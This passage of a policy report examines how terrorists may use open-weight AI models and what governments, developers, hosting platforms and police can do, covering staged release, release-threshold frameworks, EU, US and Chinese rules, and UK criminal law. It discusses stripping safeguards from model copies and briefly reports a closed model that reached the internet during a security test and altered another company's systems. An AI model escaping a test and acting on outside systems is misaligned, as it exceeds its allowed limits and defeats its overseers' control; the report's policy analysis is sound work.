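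The 75% and 10% figures are made up, and nobody has published real ones. The rate for closed models could be much lower for groups like Boko Haram, whose use of hosted services became widely known through interviews.

### The rival explanation

Terrorists may use closed chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else. The chatbots are free or cheap, work on a phone, and answer better than any model an individual could easily run at home. Boko Haram's members spoke questions aloud and uploaded pictures, which the commercial apps make simple. CSIS expects terrorist groups to rely mostly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms. Research on how terrorists choose technology would predict the same, provided that refusals are not too much of a nuisance.

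Juelich's study gives this explanation some support. A former member could have told her about a model on a laptop as easily as about a ChatGPT account, so her method didn't have the bias in the invented example, and people named only mainstream tools. But the study covers only one movement, and a fighter watching a commander type at a laptop might not know where the model was running.

Both explanations are probably true. Closed chatbots may account for most terrorist use of AI, while the record still understates the use of open-weight models. The amount of open-weight use matters a good deal for policy, because better monitoring by providers would cover only closed chatbots.

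Searches of seized devices could help to tell them apart. Police would need to look for model files and the software that runs them in every terrorism case, including those with no sign of AI, and publish how often they found any. If hidden use is common, stripped models should turn up on a substantial share of devices. Some suspects are caught because a provider reported them, and including them would make the sample contain too many users of closed models. The best sample would be people whom police found through informants, financial checks or other means unrelated to AI. Encryption and deleted files would still hide some use, so the result would be a minimum.

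Investigators could also watch what happens when a closed provider tightens its safeguards. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, note that extremists built recruitment pipelines on social media for years before the platforms assembled teams to moderate them. If terrorists have stayed with closed chatbots because refusals were manageable, stricter safeguards should lead to more requests for uncensored models in extremist chatrooms and more guides to running them. Little change would suggest that convenience matters more, or that the people who wanted a private model already had one.

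It would help if researchers did more interviews like Juelich's and asked directly whether a tool worked without an internet connection. Juelich wants studies of other Islamic State affiliates, al-Qaeda-linked groups and non-jihadist organisations. People who left such groups in 2026 or later would be particularly informative, because the software that made it easy to remove a model's safeguards came out only in late 2025, after most of the events her interviewees described.

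## Rules and tests before weights are published

The last chance to keep a model's weights away from terrorists altogether is before they are published. The possible measures, from mildest to most severe, are disclosure, required tests, staged release, capability thresholds, licensing and refusal to publish. Few of these have been made law. The European Union requires tests of the most capable open-weight models, the United States excludes open-weight models even from its voluntary tests, and China relies mostly on guidance. Official tests rarely cover terrorism as a separate subject.

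### Disclosure and required tests

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants every developer of a leading open-weight model to try to remove its refusals before release and publish what happened. He thinks a competent team would need only a few weeks. The attempt would probably succeed, because researchers have removed refusals from nearly every open-weight model they have tried. It would be more useful to report what the model can do without its refusals, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Developers could publish these results without disclosing how they removed the refusals.

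Disclosure would warn police and biosecurity agencies about a dangerous model and make a reckless release harder to defend, though it would not stop anyone from using the model. Companies have been slow to disclose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that Meta had released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one. The Trump administration has considered a different kind of disclosure, which would not show investigators what a model can do for an attacker. Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash would have to reveal that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

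Required tests would prevent a developer from skipping awkward questions. They mainly take expert time, which large companies can provide more easily than universities can. Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports required tests for open and closed models alike. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reports that five Democratic senators asked President Trump in August to back a law making tests permanent for the most advanced American models. The administration disagrees. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

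MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives a good example of why the US exemption of open-weight models from government tests is odd. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would exempt that version from the government's tests.

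Testing a copy of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed is a better answer to the usual objection that tests are pointless because attackers will use such a copy. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, and that this is no reason to leave them out in the first place. That reply doesn't quite answer the objection, since a pass by the intact model would still be weak evidence about the copy an attacker runs.

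### Staged release and GLM-5.3

The most prominent recent case of staged release is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026. The company trained it to find software flaws, and it also became much better at exploiting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 84.5% on finding known flaws in Z.ai's tests, slightly ahead of the best closed models. It scored 54.4% on building working attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 but well below the 78% scored by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

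Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners used the model in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also said it had added safeguards against malicious requests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai released the weights when the two weeks ended. The licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*.

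The delay had a plausible purpose in cybersecurity. Z.ai says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and any that maintainers repaired during the delay were no longer useful to attackers. But two weeks is a short time to repair that many flaws, and a delay does almost nothing to help against a pathogen or a shooting. It also did nothing to make the safeguards last. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights, and by September a start-up was selling access to an altered version.

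The staging was also incomplete, because the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, were already public while the full model's were still due. The more of the full model's skill the smaller one shared, the more this undermined the delay.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in the British and American tests. But Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on the attack-building test in Z.ai's comparison, so its failures are weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

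OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require vetting for users of their models with the strongest hacking skills. This protects for longer than a two-week delay, but independent researchers and small firms must apply for access and may not get it.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is meant to help developers of open-weight models near the frontier decide when to hold weights back. Tse and colleagues base the decision on four dimensions:

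- **Deployment environment** is where and under what supervision people will use the model.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause harm with it, from malicious users to errors by people who adapt it.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do for an attacker once its safeguards are gone.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through DNA-order screening and better computer security.

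A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb.

Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be lower for open weights because the developer can neither choose the users nor monitor them, and because a skilled team can increase the model's dangerous abilities through further training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a closed model becomes unacceptable when it scores 60 on a test of how much it helps with pathogens, and that an attacker's training would add 10 points. An open-weight model that scores 50 at release could then reach 60, so its threshold would be 50. The developer might set it lower still, say at 45, because nobody will be monitoring use. If the developer tests a copy that it has already given this training, the score includes the extra 10 points, and the developer should not subtract them again.

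The framework then sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for stripped or maliciously trained copies | Publishes the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Stages the release, limits downloads to approved users, or offers only a hosted service while it evaluates the weights |
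| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release |

A provider's usual controls end with publication, so the framework manages yellow-zone risks by restricting who gets the weights. If, after its weights are published, a model is found to belong in the red zone, only hosts, governments and others can still act.

The framework's greatest strength is its requirement that copies stripped of their safeguards be acceptable, because this prevents a developer from counting refusals that anyone can remove. But the framework gives no numbers and asks for a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, which gives a developer that wants to publish considerable discretion. Resilience is also hard to apply to a worldwide release. A country with strict DNA-order screening may be able to tolerate a model that a country without it cannot, yet both receive the weights on the same day. Judging by the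 less prepared country would be safer but could rule out many models.

Z.ai helped write the standard, and the framework presents Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. No outside body has to approve a developer's choice of zone.

### How *Beyond the Binary* differs

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, also reject a simple choice between open and closed models. They would make openness depend on demonstrated safety and withhold any model that cannot be released safely. Unlike Tse and colleagues, they want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting common thresholds and test methods, so that one company cannot publish a model that another considers too dangerous.

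One proposal would let credentialed researchers download models that are above a threshold but still have clear scientific value, similar to the way medical databases such as UK Biobank share records. Other users could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never exposes the weights. The sandbox is safer because downloaded weights can leak. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. However, sandboxes take money and staff to run, and they don't give users the privacy or independence that make open weights attractive.

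In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues hoped that tamper-resistant training and unlearning would eventually allow more capable models to qualify for release. Later tests of those methods have been disappointing. If models must have safeguards that survive alteration, very few dangerous models could qualify today. In practice, this would be close to Hadley's position that a controlled release or no release may be the right response when a model is highly capable and its refusals can be removed. Since refusals can nearly always be removed, the decision would usually depend on capability.

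### Licensing and refusal to publish

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a government's permission to publish a model's weights. This could stop a dangerous release even when the developer disagreed that it was dangerous. It would also cause delays and let officials favour some companies over others. MacCarthy's proposal, which combines mandatory tests with a ban on models that fail, comes close to licensing.

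Export controls can have a similar effect. An article in Just Security argues that applying them to open models would force developers to check users' identities, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. That is a serious gap for counterterrorism, because many attackers are citizens of the country they attack.

Withholding a model's weights prevents the most misuse, provided nobody steals them or publishes an equivalent model, but it also gives up every benefit of openness for that model. The companies that signed the July 2026 industry letter oppose premature restrictions, and a second Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably turn the world towards Chinese models. These objections are strong against a general ban but weaker against withholding a particular model that has failed a serious test.

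### European Union law

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law on the subject. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 53 exempts providers from the documentation and information duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, but the duties on copyright and training data still apply.

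The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it is open. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × number of training tokens

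Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, such as GLM-5.3, which has about 750 billion but uses 40 billion. If its developer had trained such a model on 30 trillion tokens (a hypothetical figure), the estimate would be 7.2 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, although the newer model is far more capable. Later training also counts and could raise the total above the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Still, a developer could publish a very capable model without triggering the Act's presumption of systemic risk.

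Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider, but only if the change is significant, which under the European Commission's guidelines generally means using at least a third of the computation that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so it would generally not count. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A restriction could work before publication, but a recall could not retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

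### United States policy

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open weights without restricting them. President Biden had set reporting requirements for advanced models in 2023, but President Trump rescinded them in January 2025.

The current policy comes from the White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to create classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

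The administration completed the voluntary framework in early August, but an official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On August 4 officials told companies that the tests would not cover open-weight models, according to two people familiar with the discussions cited by The Business Times. The Straits Times reports that the exemption includes Chinese models. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a start-up association. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so the exemption is known from press accounts, not from a published rule.

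The government has been much more forceful with a closed developer. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Lawfare later reported that the models returned on July 1.

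The directive worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. It could not have disabled downloaded copies if Anthropic had already published the weights. It was also a blunt measure, since a rule about foreigners cut off American customers too. MacCarthy thinks the threat of such measures makes the testing framework "voluntary in name only". The threat is weaker for open-weight developers, because a measure like this would have to come before they publish the weights.

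### Chinese guidance

China's binding rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in China. According to Özcan and colleagues, they cover both open and closed models but deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers of advanced models. A Chinese developer may therefore face stricter rules on its chatbot's output in China than on how its published weights could be used elsewhere.

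TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, addresses open models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users of risks and their security responsibilities, and state prohibited uses. These recommendations would do little to stop a terrorist, who will ignore a list of prohibited uses, but they give Chinese developers a reason to treat a release like GLM-5.3 as a safety decision.

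### Terrorism falls between the categories

Tech Against Terrorism complains that terrorism gets tested only as a by-product of other risks, and official rules largely support this. The American order provides for testing of only cyber capabilities, and even its section on criminal enforcement concerns hacking. The US government's separate testing agreements with closed developers also cover biological and chemical weapons. The EU's Code of Practice specifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Tse and colleagues adopt similar red lines.

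These categories cover the terrorist attacks that could kill the most people. They leave out help with firearms, ordinary explosives, choosing targets, avoiding detection and raising money. Propaganda fits only partly, because the framework's category is large-scale persuasion, while a recruiter may need to persuade only one teenager. China's security standard for public AI services is a partial exception. It requires tests for content that promotes terrorism or extremism, but these tests check the service's output and don't measure how much the model could help an attacker once its safeguards are removed.

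Hadley wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category. Specialists would write the tests and measure a model's willingness to help separately from how useful its help is. Usefulness matters more for open weights, since anyone can change the model's willingness. Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes work with security agencies, which could use classified knowledge to design tests and publish only general guidance. This arrangement would suit tests for terrorist misuse well, because police know which details have held attackers back.

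Such a test may not change many release decisions. A new model might be slightly better than existing ones at finding a target or explaining a firearm, and few governments would block a useful model for that. But police could learn from the result what to expect, and a large jump in practical help with explosives would be worth discovering before the weights are published.

### When the developer is in another country

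A government can forbid its own developers to publish model weights, but people in the country can still download weights released elsewhere. The EU partly avoids this problem because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that place models on the European market. However, the threat of fines has little effect on a developer that posts its weights online and does no business in Europe.

American officials have considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports that the administration backed off for now after the technology industry objected. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes slower pressure through procurement rules and public warnings. Amodei objects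 to a ban because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses, and that objection applies to these measures too.

MacCarthy argues that a ban could still make dangerous weights harder to get, because hosting platforms and cloud companies are within reach of American law. MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which improves safety even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison makes a ban look more effective than it would be, since each gun has to be made and moved, while one surviving copy of a file can supply everyone. Laws against child abuse images, another of MacCarthy's examples, are a closer parallel. They have not eliminated the images, but they have made them riskier to host and possess.

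The benefit to a country or company of withholding a model's weights depends on what others have already published. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, the weights of Kimi K3 were already public, and the two models scored the same on a general index of ability. The delay kept GLM-5.3's greater hacking skill from the public for two weeks, but it did nothing to prevent the use of AI for writing propaganda or planning an attack, because Kimi K3 was probably about as good at those tasks.

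MacCarthy therefore wants the United States and China to cooperate on narrow technical risks, as they already do against child abuse networks and online fraud. The United States would have more leverage if every model had to pass its tests to enter the American market, but it exempts open weights. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December 2026 that Trump said he and President Xi had agreed at their November meeting on the need for "joint guardrails". Trump gave no details, so it is unclear whether these would apply to published weights.

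## Measures after weights are public

Once a model's weights are public, governments and companies can still act against the websites that distribute copies, the businesses that rent out computers, and the people who misuse the model, and they can control the materials an attack requires. Measures against websites and rental companies mainly affect casual users and people without their own hardware. Controls on materials also affect people who run a model at home, but many attacks need no unusual materials.

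### Hosting platforms

In its October 2026 report, as quoted by The National, Tech Against Terrorism proposed that companies that host, serve, list or sell models should keep modified copies that fail an independent test out of search results, recommendations and app stores. People would have to verify their identity to get one. CBS News describes a stricter proposal, saying the group wants to prohibit stripped models from public repositories. Under the version The National quotes, security researchers could still get a stripped model by proving who they are.

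Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that some of the recommendations were "incompatible with open research", went beyond what groups including academics and open-source developers usually propose, and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. This is a strong objection to a ban, because worst-case testing and some security work require stripped models. It is a weaker objection to an identity check. Hugging Face already lets uploaders make people log in and request access before downloading a model, so part of the system needed for a check exists. A check would still be a problem for people who have good reasons not to register their name with an American company.

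The independent test would do little to separate harmful copies from useful ones. All 13 stripped models in the October round failed, so a rule about copies that fail would cover almost every stripped model, whatever its maker intended. Legitimate users would depend entirely on the identity check.

Testing need not be expensive. If Adam Hadley's figure of $500 for the benchmark covers all 162 models in the October round, testing the 29,000 repositories that advertise uncensored models would cost about $90,000. If it covers only one model, testing them all would cost $14.5 million, though a platform could avoid most of that by testing each original model and applying the result to its compressed copies.

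Finding the models is harder. Gorwa and Veale (2023), who studied moderation on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, call these marketplaces one of the trickiest problems in platform governance, because an AI system can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge an extremist video by watching it, but has to run a model to see what it produces, and the output depends on what it is asked. Platforms can search for words such as "abliterated", but uploaders would soon stop using them if platforms hid the models labelled that way.

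A platform can recognise an exact copy of a removed file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Compressing the model changes the hash, so a compressed copy no longer matches. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* discusses ways of tracing which model another came from, and the limits of those methods.

Experience with sexual images suggests that platforms would struggle. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that users appeared to have copied many of Civitai's celebrity deepfake models to Hugging Face, which had not banned their accounts when the article came out. Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Hugging Face Spaces, a service for running models in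 a web browser. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The audit found few safeguards. Hugging Face provides the computers that run Spaces, so open weights do not justify the lack of filters there.

### Inference providers and rented computers

Tech Against Terrorism's proposal also covers companies that serve models, though few seem to make full use of the control they have. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, by George Balston of RUSI, a London defence think tank, reviewed the published documentation of five prominent providers: Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI. None described a mandatory filter on every request and answer. Where filters were available, customers generally had to configure or build them in. A provider may do more than it documents, but RUSI points out that nothing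 compels providers to use filters, and that a determined criminal can look for a provider that doesn't.

Governments could therefore help by legally requiring providers to identify customers who run stripped models at scale, keep records for a limited time and investigate signs of attack planning. The law would need to define "at scale". RUSI estimates that renting the equipment for a frontier open-weight model released in July 2026 would cost £31,000–34,000 a month, but renting it for a few hours costs little. A high spending threshold would catch a company that resells a stripped model to thousands of people but miss an individual who needs it for one evening. A threshold low enough to catch that individual would also catch many students and small firms.

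The reseller is the better target because it knows which model it is offering, and one duty on it would cover all its customers. As RUSI notes, the reseller often rents its chips from another company. Governments can approach that company if the reseller ignores them. It knows who pays for its machines, though it may not know what runs on them.

Some attackers would use providers in countries without such rules, though they would have to trust an unfamiliar company with their questions. The rules would not affect anyone running a model on their own computer.

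### What investigators can reach

RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. It notes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models, so there is still time to prepare guidance and build relationships with the companies involved.

These powers already exist, and DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, lists interception, access to communications data and equipment interference among them. Interception means obtaining the content of a communication while a communications system is transmitting or storing it. Communications data shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content. Equipment interference means getting information from a device, sometimes by hacking it. The UK government's *Equipment interference code of practice* (2025) explains when officials need a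 warrant for this under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, given human rights law and the criminal law against hacking.

Which power helps depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who else may have records | How investigators could get evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's own computer | Perhaps the site that supplied the file | Seizing the computer, or equipment interference |
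| A server the suspect rents | The rental company, which has customer and payment details | Communications data, a court order to the company, or equipment interference |
| An inference provider's computers | The provider, which may also have the questions and answers | Communications data, or a court order to the provider |

When a model runs on a laptop, the questions and answers never leave the machine, so investigators cannot intercept them. They have to get into the laptop itself, which requires them to have a suspect already. An equipment interference warrant must be necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner normally has to approve it. Running an open-weight model is lawful and common, so it would rarely justify a warrant by itself. A record showing that someone had connected to Hugging Face would be almost useless as a lead, because uncensored models alone have been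 downloaded tens of millions of times. These powers can help to build a case against someone whom an informant, a relative or a suspicious purchase has already brought to police attention, but they are unlikely to reveal an unknown plotter.

Investigators have more to work with when a model runs on a rented server, although the company renting it out may be abroad. An agreement in force since October 2022 allows British investigators to demand data directly from American companies in serious cases, but Britain has no such agreement with many other countries. Parliament approved British law's broad definition of telecommunications operators years before companies began renting out language models. Guidance on which of these companies the definition covers would help avoid disputes during urgent investigations.

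Private use can leave traces. A capable model is a file of several gigabytes or more, and the software that runs it may save conversations or settings. The user may have copied answers into notes or messages, paid for equipment, or asked for help in a forum. Investigators might be able to identify which published model a seized copy came from, using methods for tracing a model's ancestry. They could then run the same model to see what it could provide, although this would not show what the suspect asked.

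If the disk is encrypted, British police can require the suspect to unlock it. Refusal carries up to five years in prison in a national security case, so a suspect who expects a much longer sentence for what the disk contains may prefer to refuse.

### Criminal law

British law already covers much of what a terrorist would do with a private model. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person can get up to 15 years in prison for collecting or possessing information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. Somebody who saves a model's instructions for a bomb could break this law, as could somebody who downloads a manual. Section 57 covers possessing an article in circumstances that give reasonable grounds to suspect a terrorist purpose. Preparing an attack can lead to a life sentence, whether or not the person uses a chatbot.

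It is less clear whether possessing the weights could be an offence under section 58. English courts have held that the information must itself call for an explanation, which excludes ordinary material that a terrorist might find useful. A general-purpose model may not meet that test, though one trained on bomb manuals might. Section 57 looks easier to apply because it depends on the circumstances of possession, such as having a model with its safeguards removed alongside a list of targets.

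The UK has a precedent for criminalising an AI tool itself. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to create images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. MLex (2026) reports that the bill became law on April 29, 2026, and that the final Act also criminalises "nudification" tools.

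Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, similarly recommended in 2025 that the government consider making it an offence to create or possess computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred.

The precedent would apply well to some models, such as the stripped chatbot that a self-described Nazi sold. Its persona and marketing are evidence of what the seller made it for, as abuse images in the training data would be for an image generator. A general-purpose stripped model comes with no such evidence. Most of what a stripped chatbot writes is also lawful, whereas abuse images are illegal in themselves.

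Other proposals would punish malicious fine-tuning, which means retraining a model to help with violence. It can be fairly easy to prove that someone altered a model if they published it from an account in their own name, but it is harder to prove why they did it. A security tester, a hobbyist and an extremist could use the same software on the same model and end up with identical files.

If prosecutors did not have to prove intent, the offence would cover all three, as well as the OpenAI staff who did worst-case testing of gpt-oss. Depending on its wording, it might even cover a hospital that weakened a model's refusals by accident. Requiring proof of an intention to assist terrorism would protect these people. But if police have messages or plans that prove this intention, they can often already charge the person with preparing an attack.

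A new offence would therefore be most useful against suppliers who plan no attack themselves but know that extremists want their product. Even against these suppliers, general laws against assisting crime may be enough. Many suppliers also use pseudonyms or live abroad, and a conviction does not remove copies that other people have downloaded.

Researchers need protection under any of these laws. Section 58 has a defence of reasonable excuse, which can include journalism and academic research, but it helps researchers only once police are already investigating them. For the new laws on sexual images, the government proposed a specific defence for people who test whether AI models will produce child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images or extreme pornography. The ministerial answer describing this defence, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime*, does not mention terrorism. Parliament could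 create a similar defence for accredited testers who check models for terrorism risks, so that laboratories would not have to guess what a court would find reasonable.

Lawmakers have also tried to make it a crime for companies to offer unsafe chatbots. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* describes amendments that, for adult users, would have covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, which regulates online platforms, and MLex reports that the new law is set to bring chatbots within that Act's rules on illegal content. This could cover a company that offers the British public a model stripped of its safeguards, but it cannot cover a model that someone runs privately, because there is no service provider to regulate.

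### Materials, targets and recruitment

Causing mass harm takes special knowledge. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. If open-weight models supply some of the missing knowledge, the other obstacles to such attacks become more important.

Controls on materials work whichever model an attacker uses. In Britain, members of the public need a licence to buy certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives, and sellers must report suspicious purchases. The European Union has comparable rules. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

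The earlier seven-step calculation shows how valuable one such control could be. There, raising the chance at each step from 50% to 60% lifted the overall chance from 0.8% to 2.8%. Now suppose that a control on materials cut the chance at one step to 10% while the model still helped with the other six:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.5%

The assisted attacker would then be less likely to succeed than an unassisted one was before the control. These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if the attacker has no other way to complete the controlled step. An attacker can get around the control by finding a seller that does not check or a recipe that uses unregulated substances, and a capable model might help with that search. Regulators should therefore test whether stripped models suggest substitutes, and tell sellers which new combinations of purchases to report.

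Controls on purchases do much less to prevent attacks with vehicles and knives, which are in everyday use, so protecting targets helps more. A barrier stops a vehicle whether or not the driver used a chatbot to choose the street, and staff who know how to lock doors and guide people out can save lives in many kinds of attack. From April 2027 at the earliest, the UK's Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 will require venues that expect 200 people or more to have such procedures, with stricter duties from 800. Smaller venues and open streets will remain exposed, and an attacker may move to an easier target. Barriers also don't protect against propaganda or malicious code, though repairing software flaws quickly and keeping backups is the nearest equivalent for malicious code.

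Preventing radicalisation can reduce the number of people who attempt an attack. It relies on teachers, relatives and friends noticing a change in someone, which they may do even if no company can see the person's conversations. LBC reports that children aged 11 to 15 made up 36% of referrals to Prevent, Britain's counter-radicalisation programme, in the year to September 2025. A referral only means that somebody was worried, so the figure does not show how many of these children were dangerous or whether AI had influenced them.

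A private chatbot may make the work harder because nobody else takes part in the conversation, whereas another member or an undercover officer may see the messages a teenager leaves in an extremist chatroom. Even without knowing which model a child used, Prevent staff could at least ask about chatbots when they assess a referral, and teachers could learn that some chatbots encourage violence.

### Threat assessment and shared intelligence

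Governments cannot direct these measures well without knowing which models terrorists use and for what. Tech Against Terrorism wants them to treat the spread of models stripped of their safeguards as a major national security concern, track it and plan for it. Tracking would be most useful if it recorded what the models could do as well as how many there were, since one large model offered as a cheap service may matter more than a thousand small ones.

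In the United States, the proposed Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require yearly reports to Congress for six years. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, says the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would write them in consultation with the Department of Homeland Security. The bill would not require developers to test their models or reduce the risk. It was still a proposal when Heath wrote in August 2026. If it has not become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

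Even a bill that only requires reports could be useful, if the reports contain more than a yearly statement that the threat is growing. They could include the results of systematic searches of seized devices, and forecasts that readers can check later. For example, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur.

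Heath also wants a permanent channel for intelligence about terrorist use of AI. It would work like an information sharing and analysis centre, through which companies in one industry collect, check and share warnings. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which most large AI developers or their parent companies have joined, could run it. The forum already shares hashes of known terrorist material so that its members can recognise copies. New text or images from a model have no known hash, so Heath proposes also sharing patterns of misuse and methods of getting around refusals. The channel would include government institutes such as AISI and CAISI, each of which would have a dedicated terrorism unit with long-term funding.

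Providers of hosted models could make weak warnings more useful by sharing them with police. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are planning attacks, and its filter flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag nine planners and about 1,000 innocent people. If police intelligence also pointed to seven of those planners but only 1% of those innocent people, about 17 names would be left, which is few enough to investigate. But the provider would have given police the names of about 1,000 innocent people, which is a good reason to require a legal threshold and independent oversight before it shares anything that identifies a customer.

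When a model runs on somebody's own computer, no provider has a warning to pass on, so useful information would have to come mainly from the police. They can learn from a seized device which model a plotter chose, which answers helped and what the model got wrong. They could give developers and government testers a summary without the operational details. Developers could then test their next model for the same kind of help before deciding whether to publish its weights.
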